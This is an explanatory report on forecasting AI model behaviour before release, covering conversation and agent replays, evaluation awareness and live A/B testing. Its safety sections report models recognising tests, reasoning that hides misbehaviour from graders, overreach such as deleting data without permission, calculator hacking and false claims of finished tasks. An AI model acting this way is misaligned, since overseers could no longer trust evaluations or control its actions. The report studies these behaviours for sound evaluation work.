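The researchers registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before the release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the outcomes. With the new forecasts, the comparison with the old rate gave p = 0.20. They later found they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which favoured replay. Correcting this raised the p-value to 0.66. Correcting a separate error raised the p-value for the comparison with difficult prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. Because they made both corrections after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat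 the result for difficult prompts as confirmation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, made the first public forecast, putting harassment at about 47 per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because the live service has safety layers besides the model's own training, but the study later measured 63 per 100,000.

The evidence that replaying conversations can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour comes from a single case. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers detected it when they later ran their audit on replayed conversations. The audit would also have detected it if they had run it before release. The behaviour was fairly common, so this case is little evidence of whether the audit would find a rarer one.

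### Conversations or environment?

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model or because the copied environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release to separate these causes. GPT-5.4 writes the replies in every cell of this table.

| | Users' conversations with GPT-5.2 | Users' conversations with GPT-5.4 |
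|---|---|---|
| Copied environment | The forecast | Replay on its own traffic |
| Real environment | Not observed | The real rate |

The two cells in the top row differ only in the conversations, and the two in the right-hand column only in the environment. The total error is the product of the two differences:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / own-traffic replay) × (own-traffic replay / forecast)

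The largest errors came mainly from the imperfect copy of the environment. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight (21/2.5).

An imperfect copy of the original conditions is likely to distort behaviours that depend on tools the most. For example, browser misuse can appear only if the model has a browser, and the form it takes may depend on what the browser returns. Search results also change from day to day. But the researchers suspect that the main cause of the mismatch was generating the replies with different software from that of the live service. They say they have since fixed this.

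The 2.5-fold estimate has its own weakness because it measures the effect of new conversations inside the faulty copy. If the copy suppressed calculator hacking in all conversations, it would also hide any increase that the new conversations caused. Checking for this interaction would require data for the empty cell in the table, where GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's users in the real environment. A live test provides that data.

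The choice of dates also matters, because the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. The researchers had drawn prefixes from a long period and concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. They could not be sure, because OpenAI had also updated the models' instructions during those weeks.

A developer can reduce the effect of a poor copy by replaying the same conversations with both models and comparing the results, as in an ordinary A/B test. If the copy halves both models' rates, their ratio stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this method to predict about as much disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5, apart from a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of about 40% in poor responses on mental health. Both changes were statistically significant, but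 the threshold was lenient (0.1, with no correction for testing many behaviours), so either could be a false alarm.

The bias cancels only if it affects both models equally. If one model relies on the browser more than the other, a faulty browser will distort the comparison.

The copy had improved by the time OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, with a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. But the replay software had changed so much that the company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only release in this series with a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome and a published check against real use.

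### Does a replay look like a test?

Replay should reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behavior in a test misleading. Williams and colleagues used three measures of this awareness on GPT-5.2's replies in real conversations, replays, and standard tests of capability and alignment. For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. For the other two, a grader searched the model's written reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness.

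| | Real use | Replay | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

In most of the 5% of real conversations that looked like tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Standard tests were recognizable mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions.

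This is good evidence that replayed chats look like real ones. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. A new candidate has to continue from another model's replies, and a capable one might detect the difference.

### Replaying agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and many of them change files or contact other systems. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, because the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had done with GPT-5.4, to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave.

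The simulator could look up the original run, so that a command identical to one in that run could get the same result. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search a database of past tool responses, and make read-only requests to network services. To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

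That result is probably somewhat optimistic, since the researchers tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds. With newer models and judges, the figure was about 42%. Realistic-looking endings also don't guarantee realistic rates of misbehaviour. As a more direct check, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, and the rates were close to those in real use.

Agent replays have since correctly predicted one change. OpenAI used them to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would show more severe overreach, such as deleting data without permission, than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of the company's internal use then found an increase of similar size.

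OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later comparison, in which the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.06%) and 73 of Sol's (0.13%). If the flags are independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

Besides chance and better conduct, awareness of being tested could explain why Astra had fewer severe flags than Sol. Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several other models, so it is unclear whether the replays looked artificial or Astra would be equally suspicious in real use. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags, which makes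 awareness a less likely explanation. But this exclusion could not detect awareness that the models didn't write down.

The grader also relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The grader could therefore have flagged fewer of Astra's runs partly because it missed more misbehaviour. Human reviewers could test this by examining the actions in a random sample of unflagged runs from both models.

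### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5 models. Forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would show more of a behaviour in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

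The public data are good enough to separate common problems from rare ones but often not to choose between two similar models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models. The forecasts ranged over four orders of magnitude, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were far larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

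Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing them in the reasoning.

Anyone can replay WildChat, so it also allows comparisons between models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a testing tool that stages invented high-risk situations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). Ordinary chats may therefore reveal something about how models behave in dangerous situations, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score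 may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts.

The judge is an OpenAI model, so it may favour replies that follow OpenAI's policies. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but the two judges may share the same bias, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

### Personal history

A reply may depend on information outside the text of the conversation, because chat services can store facts about a user or draw on past searches. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, tested how much this matters with 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users. (A different Wang measured the noise in benchmark results.) The participants pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and returned the answers. The researchers sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini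 2.0 Flash, without any stored history.

The answers varied more in people's own accounts. When asked to recommend five companies, the models included Tesla 93% of the time without history, compared with 35% in users' accounts. On two medical questions from MMLU, the answers in users' accounts were also more spread out and included options that never appeared without history. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models' answers already varied, so these results do not show how often history changes an answer in general.

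An account may also differ from a bare model in its built-in instructions and settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of history. Wang and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, where they simulated ten users by putting either an old WildChat conversation or a description of a person before each of 514 MMLU questions. Scores varied more between these users than between repeated runs without history. Gemini's scores were also lower for the simulated users than in any run without history. The variation was comparable to the 3.7 points between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, so it is large enough to change the winner of a close A/B comparison.

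A replay that restores only the visible conversation would miss this effect. The developer would also need to restore what the service knew about the user at the time. Doing so raises a privacy problem, because the researchers removed identifying details from the conversations before replaying them.

### What replay cannot show

Replaying a random sample of conversations can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI says its replays cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Comparing how often two models show a rare behaviour is even harder than finding it. By the usual formula for 80% power, detecting a rise from 10 to 15 flags per 100,000 replies takes about 780,000 independent replies from each model. Developers therefore still need tests that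 deliberately provoke dangerous failures.

Faulty graders are harder to notice, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured after release. Suppose a new model cuts a behaviour from 10 to 5 cases per 100,000 replies, and the grader wrongly flags another 10 per 100,000 from each model. The measured rate would fall by a quarter, from 20 to 15, instead of by half. A replay could forecast 15 and the company could measure 15 after release, even though 10 of those 15 flags were false. Only a separate check, such as human review of a sample, would expose the error.

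The replay process can also create false flags. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but the company suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other. If so, comparing the models would not cancel out the error.

Old conversations also cannot contain uses that a new model makes possible. If the candidate is the first model that can manage a user's bank account, stored conversations will contain no requests to do so. They also won't cover a new tool or a sudden news event. The GPT-5 releases were similar enough for old conversations to remain useful, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a large jump in capabilities.

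Finally, a replay stops after one reply. If the old model answered a question and the candidate asks for more details instead, the user's stored next message no longer fits. Simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts, but a simulated user may not react as a real one would. Over weeks, people may learn to trust a better model with riskier tasks or stop checking its work. Those changes depend on the candidate's behaviour, so they appear only once real people use it.

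## Randomised tests on live users

A live test can measure how people change their behaviour in response to a new model. Companies usually expose users to the new model in stages because it may be worse than the old one.

### From silent running to full release

In silent parallel running, the service sends a copy of each live request to the candidate but shows users only the control's reply. Both models receive the same requests, so engineers can make a paired comparison of their speed, error rates and graded replies. For a chat model, this supplies the case missing from OpenAI's replay analysis, in which a new model answers the old model's users in the real environment. An agent needs simulated tools at this stage, or both variants might book the same flight.

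The company then runs a canary release, giving the candidate to a small random share of users, such as 1%, so that engineers can catch serious faults. A larger randomised test then measures the candidate's effect. If the result is good, the company gradually extends the candidate to everyone.

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) examined how teams at LinkedIn, which then ran over 5,000 experiments a year, went through these stages. An average experiment took four steps of about six days each, and teams spent almost as long at a 5% share of users as at 50%. If a share q of N users receives the candidate, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1/(Nq(1 − q)). The variance is therefore about five times as large at 5% as at 50%, so it takes longer to measure an effect at the smaller share.

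A longer test on a smaller share of traffic can also do more harm. Two weeks at a 10% share expose as much traffic to the candidate as 1.4 days of full release, while two days at 50% expose only one day's worth. In one of the paper's examples, a candidate reduces revenue by 1%, and the two-day test at 50% would detect the loss while the two-week test at 10% would miss it.

Xu, Duan and Huang recommend using the early steps only to rule out serious harm, then moving quickly to equal groups and keeping them for at least a week. A one-day test overrepresents heavy users. After release, a company can keep about 5% of users on the old version for a month or more to see whether the effect lasts.

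### What to assign and what to measure

An experimenter can randomly assign users, devices, single conversations or whole countries to different versions of a model. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes tests of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Most of these tests assign conversations because this gives more data points, so the same student may get version A in one conversation and version B in the next. Such a test cannot measure effects that build up over time, because a student who learns algebra from A will also do better in the next conversation with B.

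Assigning students rather than conversations avoids this problem but leaves fewer independent units, because twenty conversations with one student form a cluster, like several questions about one text.

The main outcome is the measure that the candidate should improve, and guardrails are measures that it must not make much worse. In *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026), a language model reordered property listings in a month-long live test. Users clicked 5.3% more often, but responses took 4.2 seconds longer and running costs rose by about 7%. The developers judged the trade-off worthwhile, partly because users also scheduled more visits. However, in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), virtual agents took between 1.5 and 6.5 seconds to reply, and slower replies made participants less willing to use them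 again. A month-long test may be too short to show this effect.

The lack of a significant change in a guardrail measure is weak evidence of safety, as *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) acknowledges about its own live tests. To show safety, as to show that two models are equally robust, the confidence interval has to exclude any drop larger than a limit set in advance. Strict limits on many measures would block good candidates by chance. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system for testing recommendation models that handles this by blocking a candidate after a severe drop, sending moderate drops to a human reviewer, and only monitoring some measures.

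Experimenters should also check that the groups have the intended sizes. If 100,000 users each have an equal chance of joining either group, the standard deviation of each group's size is 158. A split of 50,800 to 49,200 is about five standard deviations from equality, so it almost certainly means the assignment or data collection is faulty. Statisticians call this a sample ratio mismatch.

### Looking at the results early

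Engineers want to stop a harmful test as soon as possible, so they check the results repeatedly. But an ordinary p-value is valid for only one check. With five equally spaced checks and a threshold of 0.05 at each, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe how Netflix solved this problem for canary releases. Their method estimates the whole distribution of an outcome in each group, such as the delay between pressing play and seeing the video. Around each estimated distribution is a band that contains the true one with probability 1 − α. For a single look at n observations, the band extends above and below the estimate by

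ε = √[ ln(2/α) / (2n) ]

For a band that remains valid however often anyone looks, the distance is

ε = 0.85 √[ (ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n ]

The test reports a difference as soon as the two groups' bands separate at any point. With 10,000 observations and α = 0.05, a band extends 1.4 percentage points on each side of the measured values if the results are checked only once, and 2.8 points if they can be checked at any time. Because the band is twice as wide, matching the original precision would take about four times as much data. In return, the test can stop almost at once when a fault is large.

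In one Netflix test, a bug prevented some videos from starting, and the method detected it in about 11 seconds. In another, the new software lengthened the delay before playback, and the method detected this in about 65 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. The newer method can also end a test of a harmless candidate once the bands show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance chosen in advance.

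Both examples were ordinary software faults that appeared immediately. The method is well suited to detecting crashes or slow replies during a canary release of a model, but a test that passes within minutes provides no information about weekend users or effects that take days to appear.

### When the average hides a harmed group

Suppose model B raises the success rate by 1 point for 95% of users and lowers it by 10 points for the other 5%. The average effect is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45 points, so a company that looked only at the average would release B.

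For 80% power at the 5% significance level, a live test with two equal groups needs roughly

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

users per group, where p is the baseline success rate and d the effect to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The factor of 2 is there because each user tries only one model, so both groups add to the variance. With a baseline of 80%, the required numbers per group are as follows.

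| Users examined | Effect | Needed among these users | Needed in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.45 points | 126,000 | 126,000 |
| The harmed 5% | −10 points | 256 | 5,100 |
| A broader 25% that includes all the harmed users | −1.2 points | 17,800 | 71,000 |

The harm is much easier to detect than the average benefit. A test large enough to establish the 0.45-point gain would include about 6,300 of the harmed users in each group, about 25 times the number needed to detect their loss. If the company examined 20 segments of this size and applied the Bonferroni correction, it would still need only about 9,600 users per group to detect the harm.

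But someone has to think of examining that segment. Suppose the harmed users mix two languages in one message and are spread evenly across countries and devices. Every country and every type of device then shows a gain of 0.45 points, however large the test. The broader segment in the table partly hides the harm because it also includes users who benefit.

A live test becomes a robustness test if the company names user segments in advance and treats each one as a condition. The company can also search the data afterwards for segments that did badly. As with the worst of several alterations, it then needs to confirm any finding on other users. Netflix's comparison of whole distributions can reveal some harm to groups that nobody has named, because very long delays for a few users change the upper end of the distribution. This does not work when the outcome is either success or failure, because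 the average then determines the whole distribution.

### Microsoft's tests on Windows

*Evolving Software to be ML-Driven Utilizing Real-World A/B Testing*, by Li, Chai and colleagues, describes more than ten live tests on millions of PCs between 2018 and 2020. Microsoft was adding machine learning to two features of Windows. One model predicted whether someone was about to use a PC, so that Windows could postpone an automatic restart after an update. The other predicted whether a user would answer a survey, so that Windows could show it at a better moment.

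The tests compared each feature with and without its model, compared different probability thresholds for acting on a prediction, and compared updated models with old ones. They began on PCs inside the company, continued with Windows Insiders, who volunteer to run unfinished versions of Windows, and then moved to ordinary users.

Insiders did not represent ordinary users well. In their test of the restart model, the share of PCs that restarted automatically fell significantly, even though more PCs completed their updates. This happened because Insiders are keen to get new features and often restarted their machines themselves. Some of the other PCs ran the unfinished version only briefly, so Windows postponed a restart and had no later opportunity to carry it out. The team expected neither pattern among ordinary users. The initial model was also trained on data from Insiders' PCs, and retraining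 it on data from ordinary users significantly reduced interruptions.

The survey model raised the response rate and the satisfaction score, but the total number of responses fell sharply. This was partly because users must spend a minimum time on a new version before Windows surveys them. Insiders receive new versions so often that a postponed survey might never appear.

The restart model also turned out to affect laptops differently from desktops, so the team trained a separate model for each. The survey model prompted owners of older PCs less often, which could have left their opinions out of the results. Li, Chai and colleagues conclude that developers may not know in advance which groups a model will treat unfairly, so they need to investigate after deployment as well. Laptops and desktops are easy to compare once someone thinks to do so, because Windows records which is which, but the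 users harmed by a language model may share nothing that the company records.

The restart model also created a sample ratio mismatch by working as intended. One outcome was the time between an automatic restart and the user's return, which could be measured only on PCs that restarted automatically. Because the model prevented some of these restarts, the two groups' averages came from different kinds of PCs.

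A chatbot test can mislead in the same way. Suppose the control model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, while the candidate declines the 20 hardest and gets 72 of the other 80 right. The candidate's accuracy on the questions it answers is 90%, compared with the control's 80%, but fewer users get a correct answer. Microsoft's team recommends also measuring outcomes for every PC in the test, such as the share that complete an update.

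The team also advises adding a model to existing rules before replacing them, keeping models separate from other code so that engineers can update them safely, and preferring simple models whose predictions they can explain. It found no general rule for deciding which results from Insiders would hold for everyone. The paper, written by Microsoft employees, covers two features and gives few effect sizes, so it is better evidence that such surprises happen than of how often they happen.

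### Different periods and deliberate faults

Users may try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) calls this a novelty effect and warns that the results of short tests can differ substantially from lasting effects. For example, if a candidate model's advantage starts at 3 points and falls by 0.4 points a day, its average advantage over a one-week test is 1.8 points, but its advantage on the last day is only 0.6 points.

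*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes an algorithm that flags experiments with a steady trend in the daily effect. It flagged many, and in most cases the experimenters had not expected a novelty effect. Starting a test on a weekend can produce a similar trend, so flagged experiments need checking. Comparing users who are new to the candidate with users who have seen it many times gives a more direct measure of novelty.

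A company often retrains a model because its data have shifted, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the same shift may have corrupted the new model. The data may also change during the test. Random assignment exposes both variants to the same changes, which keeps the comparison fair for that period. To learn whether the candidate's advantage holds in other periods, the company has to repeat the test or keep a control group running.

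Experimenters can create bad conditions instead of waiting for them. In *Automating chaos experiments in production*, Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) describe how Netflix deliberately makes parts of its own service fail. In one example, the service that stores where viewers stopped watching returns errors for a random 1% of users, while another 1% serve as the control. Viewers should still be able to play videos, though not from where they left off. Other experiments add a delay instead of an error. One delay of about 900 milliseconds revealed that the software waited too long for a slow component, blocking other requests.

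To limit the possible damage, Netflix runs the experiments only on weekdays between 9 and 5, affects at most 5% of traffic in any region and stops them automatically if too many users have trouble. These limits also restrict what the experiments can find. If videos stopped playing on one rare brand of television, the overall count of successful starts would hardly change. Including more owners of that television would help, but would also expose more of them to the fault, which Netflix has been reluctant to do.

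The result applies only to the fault that engineers inject. In one test, the system coped well when a component returned errors. A later real incident involved a different fault. None of that component's servers appeared in the directory that other components use to find them.

Netflix compared the same software with and without a fault, which measures the effect of the fault. Testing whether the fault degrades model B less than model A requires four groups, one for each combination of model and condition. With a baseline of 80%, detecting a 4-point interaction takes about 3,200 users per group, or 12,800 in all, half of whom experience the fault. Detecting a simple 4-point difference between A and B takes about 3,200 users in total.

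### Models that learn from each other's users

The estimate from a live test assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on which variant other users receive. Violations of this assumption, called interference, occur in many tests of recommendation systems because both variants keep learning from the same pool of clicks.

Suppose model A sometimes recommends unfamiliar items to test whether people like them, while model B always recommends the item with the best record so far. Some of A's experiments will be poor recommendations. If the two models share data, B can use the results of those experiments without making the poor recommendations itself, so it may win the test. After release, B will no longer receive data from A's experiments.

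Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, simulated this with 11 items and two million rounds for each method. When the methods shared data, those that always chose the apparently best item did very well. When each method learned only from its own results, Thompson sampling, which experiments more with items whose quality is uncertain, did best. A method that sometimes chose at random rose from last place to second.

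Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove when such reversals occur in simple models of recommendation in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. Sharing data makes the worse variant look like the better one, on average, if its flaw is experimenting too little, but the test still ranks the variants correctly if its flaw is experimenting too much. They propose checking the result during the gradual rollout. Overall performance should improve as the apparent winner receives a larger share of users. If performance gets worse, the test has probably chosen the wrong model.

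*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence of this interference in a real service. A large recommendation system promoted recent content in a quarter of the test's traffic, assigned by country. Control countries whose users had similar tastes to those in the treated countries also began to consume more recent content. Data from the treated countries may have changed recommendations in these control countries, but similarity between countries was not randomly assigned, so something else could have caused the pattern.

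The obvious remedy is to let each variant learn only from its own users. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, compared this with three alternatives in a simulated video service. One of them, weighted training, uses all the data but applies importance weighting. When training the candidate, it gives each observation x the weight

w(x) = P(candidate | x) / p

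Here p is the share of users assigned to the candidate, and P(candidate | x) is the probability that an observation like x came from one of those users. For example, if the groups are equal and long videos make up 60% of views in the candidate's group and 40% in the control's, each view of a long video gets a weight of 1.2 and each view of a short one gets 0.8. The weighted data then contain 60% long videos, as they would if everyone had the candidate.

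The table gives results for one outcome, the share of short videos among the videos users received. The first two columns come from 100 simulated tests of two different variants, and the last comes from 100 tests of identical variants.

| Training during the test | Average error | Standard deviation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both variants use all data | +1.8 points | 0.2 points | 4% |
| No training | +1.1 points | 0.1 points | 6% |
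| Each uses only its own data | −0.3 points | 1.5 points | 94% |
| Both use all data, with weights | +0.2 points | 0.4 points | 45% |

Separating the data removed most of the bias but produced false alarms in nearly every test of identical variants. All users in a group depend on the same trained model, so a chance difference in training affects them together, but the usual standard error is calculated as if they were independent. Weighted training had the least bias, but its false-alarm rate was still nine times the intended 5%, though it was 11% for the share of videos that users finished. An experimenter who adopts either remedy also needs a better estimate of the uncertainty, which Si leaves to future work.

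A company that tests two fixed language models avoids the problem of shared training. But Jeunen notes that interference can also come from shared features that change during the test. An example would be a store of user preferences that both models read and update.

### Variants that compete for the same audience

Variants can also interfere with one another by competing. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, tested a new algorithm for promoting videos on Weixin Channels, a Chinese video service. In one part of the experiment, they applied it to a random half of the creators, whose videos received 56% of the views, 27% more than the control videos' 44%. Much of such a lead can disappear when every creator has the new algorithm, because there are no longer creators without it to take views from.

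To measure the effect of a full release, the researchers also ran two separate markets, each with its own third of the viewers and creators. One used only the new algorithm and the other only the old. On one of the three outcomes, the ordinary comparison showed a significant improvement, while the separate markets showed a significant decline. A properly randomised test could therefore have led the company to release a worse algorithm. Correcting the ordinary estimate with a statistical model of how videos compete for views brought it close to the results from the separate markets.

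Separate markets can themselves reduce viewing, because each viewer sees content from fewer creators. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured this effect at the social media company Snap by running the same algorithm everywhere and changing only how many creators each viewer could see. Reducing the share of creators from 70% to 10% lowered the time spent watching content from unfamiliar creators by 12.3%. In a market with 2% of viewers and creators, that time fell by 29.8%. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

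If two equally small markets lose the same amount, the loss cancels out of the comparison, but not if one algorithm depends more on a large choice of videos. Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, propose assigning both sides at random without separating the markets. Their method compares pairs in which both sides have the candidate with pairs in which neither does, and uses the mixed pairs to correct for competition. The evidence so far comes from simulations, where the method had the lowest bias across a wide range of markets.

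### What random assignment establishes

If assignment is correct, the data are complete and there is no interference, a live test gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's average effect on the tested users during the test period. No other experiment measures that effect so directly, because a live test includes users' real tasks and reactions. Applying the result to new countries, later months or a very different mix of tasks requires the same kinds of assumptions as an offline test.

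A live test also has to let failures happen in order to count them. Suppose a severe failure affects one user in 100,000 with the control, and the company wants to know whether the candidate doubles that rate. For 80% power, it needs about 2.35 million users per group. If the candidate does double the rate, about 47 people in its group and 24 in the control group will experience the failure.

Those numbers are trivial if the failure is a video that does not start. But if a company suspects that the candidate model gives dangerous medical advice or encourages self-harm, it cannot justify testing this on live users. It first has to look for the failure offline, using tests designed to provoke it. Frequent checks during a live test can reduce the number of people harmed, but a stopping rule takes effect only after failures have happened.

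## Whether offline comparisons predict live results

Offline tests avoid exposing users to a bad model, but an offline score is only a proxy for the outcome the company cares about. To find out how good a proxy is, researchers need variants tested both offline and on live users, so they can check whether the ones that improved offline also improved live.

### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

The best-known negative result comes from the travel site Booking.com. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) covers about 150 models that the site had put into service. In 23 cases, it compares a model that had already proved its value in a live test with a proposed successor. The offline measure was how well a model classified or ranked items, and the live measure was a business outcome from a randomised test, such as the share of visitors who made a booking (description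 reproduced in Motohashi, 2019, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*).

The correlation between offline gains and business gains was −0.1, according to Data Science Central's *Surprise*. With 23 comparisons, the standard formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.49 to 0.33, which rules out a strong positive relation but not a modest one.

The way companies choose candidates for live tests also weakens the correlation. Models with poor offline scores rarely reach users, so the tested models have similar scores. Let r be the correlation over all the models a company trains, and u the spread of offline scores among the tested models as a fraction of the spread among all of them. If the relation is linear with constant scatter, the correlation among the tested models is

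r_tested = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.6 and u = 0.4, this is only 0.29. An offline test can therefore be good at rejecting bad models and still look almost useless for ranking the models that pass.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest four other explanations. A mature product may have little left to gain from a better model. The old and new models may agree so often that few users see any difference. People may find very accurate predictions unsettling. Finally, the offline measure may reward something other than bookings. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was viewing. This encouraged clicks, presumably because users wanted to compare the hotels, but having so many similar options put them off booking.

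In Motohashi's example, the old model is right in 80% of cases, and the new one corrects half of its errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases. Accuracy rises to 85%, but the models differ in only 15% of cases. If the new model raises bookings by 2 points among users for whom the models differ, the gain over all users is 0.3 points, which is much harder to detect. Booking.com's experimenters therefore compare results only where the two models disagree.

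An accuracy score also leaves out speed. When Booking.com deliberately made its service about 30% slower, the booking rate fell by about 0.5%. A model that makes better predictions but takes longer could therefore lose bookings.

### The three links in Meta's audit

Many live tests end without a clear winner. *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models*, a study from Amazon, used billions of customer searches to compare 114 pairs of models. Most companies have less data, so they need a way to score a prediction when the live result is unclear.

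Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) propose one in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, an audit of a conversational assistant at Meta. They compared offline predictions with live results for 489 contrasts (comparisons of one candidate with its control) from 27 experiments. The outcome was engagement, or how much people used the assistant over seven days.

Each variant first replies to 4,832 stored conversations, each cut off at a user's message. A classifier then estimates how likely the user would be to return for a new session within six hours. The raw score is the difference between the candidate's average and the control's. A formula fitted to past experiments combines this score with three other features to predict the difference in engagement. One of the three is whether the candidate belongs to a higher, lower or equal tier of capability. Meta has not published the formula's weights.

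The prediction can be right only if three links hold.

- **Label to outcome.** Returning within six hours has to reflect engagement over a week. If it doesn't, even a perfect classifier predicts the wrong thing.
- **Scorer to behaviour.** The classifier learned from earlier models' replies and has to respond sensibly to the candidate's. If long replies used to go with return visits, it may favour a candidate that is merely wordy.
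- **Test suite to experiment.** The stored conversations, the averaging and the formula have to preserve the differences that appear in live use. A suite with only English conversations could miss a fault in Spanish.

The audit tests all three links together, so good agreement is evidence that the whole procedure works but does not show that each link is sound.

### Calls, abstentions and F1

Li and colleagues use the proxy to predict a direction, up or down, only if the evidence is strong enough. They resample the test conversations 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for the predicted difference, and predict a direction only if that interval excludes zero. They count a live result as clear only if its own 95% interval excludes zero, and a predicted direction as correct if it matches the direction of a clear live result.

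Precision is the share of calls that are correct, and recall is the share of clear live results that the proxy called correctly. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + all clear live results)

The main test used 113 contrasts from eight experiments that ran after Meta had frozen the formula. The calibrated score, which is the formula's output, gave 75 predictions. Of these, 58 were correct and none were in the wrong direction. There were 68 clear live results, so precision was 77%, recall was 85% and F1 was 81.1%. The raw score gave 72 predictions, of which 24 were correct and 31 were in the wrong direction, for an F1 of 34.3%.

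F1 treats a wrong-direction call the same as a call on a contrast whose live result is unclear, although the first could lead a company to choose the worse model. Counting wrong-direction calls separately is therefore useful. On 286 earlier contrasts, the raw score produced 18 wrong-direction calls when every contrast had to be called and 8 when abstaining was allowed, while the calibrated score produced 2.

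The interval used to decide when to abstain accounts only for the choice of test conversations. It leaves out randomness in the replies and errors in the formula, so it is not a forecast range for the live result.

### Models of similar and different capability

The 113 contrasts give a very different picture when split by capability tier.

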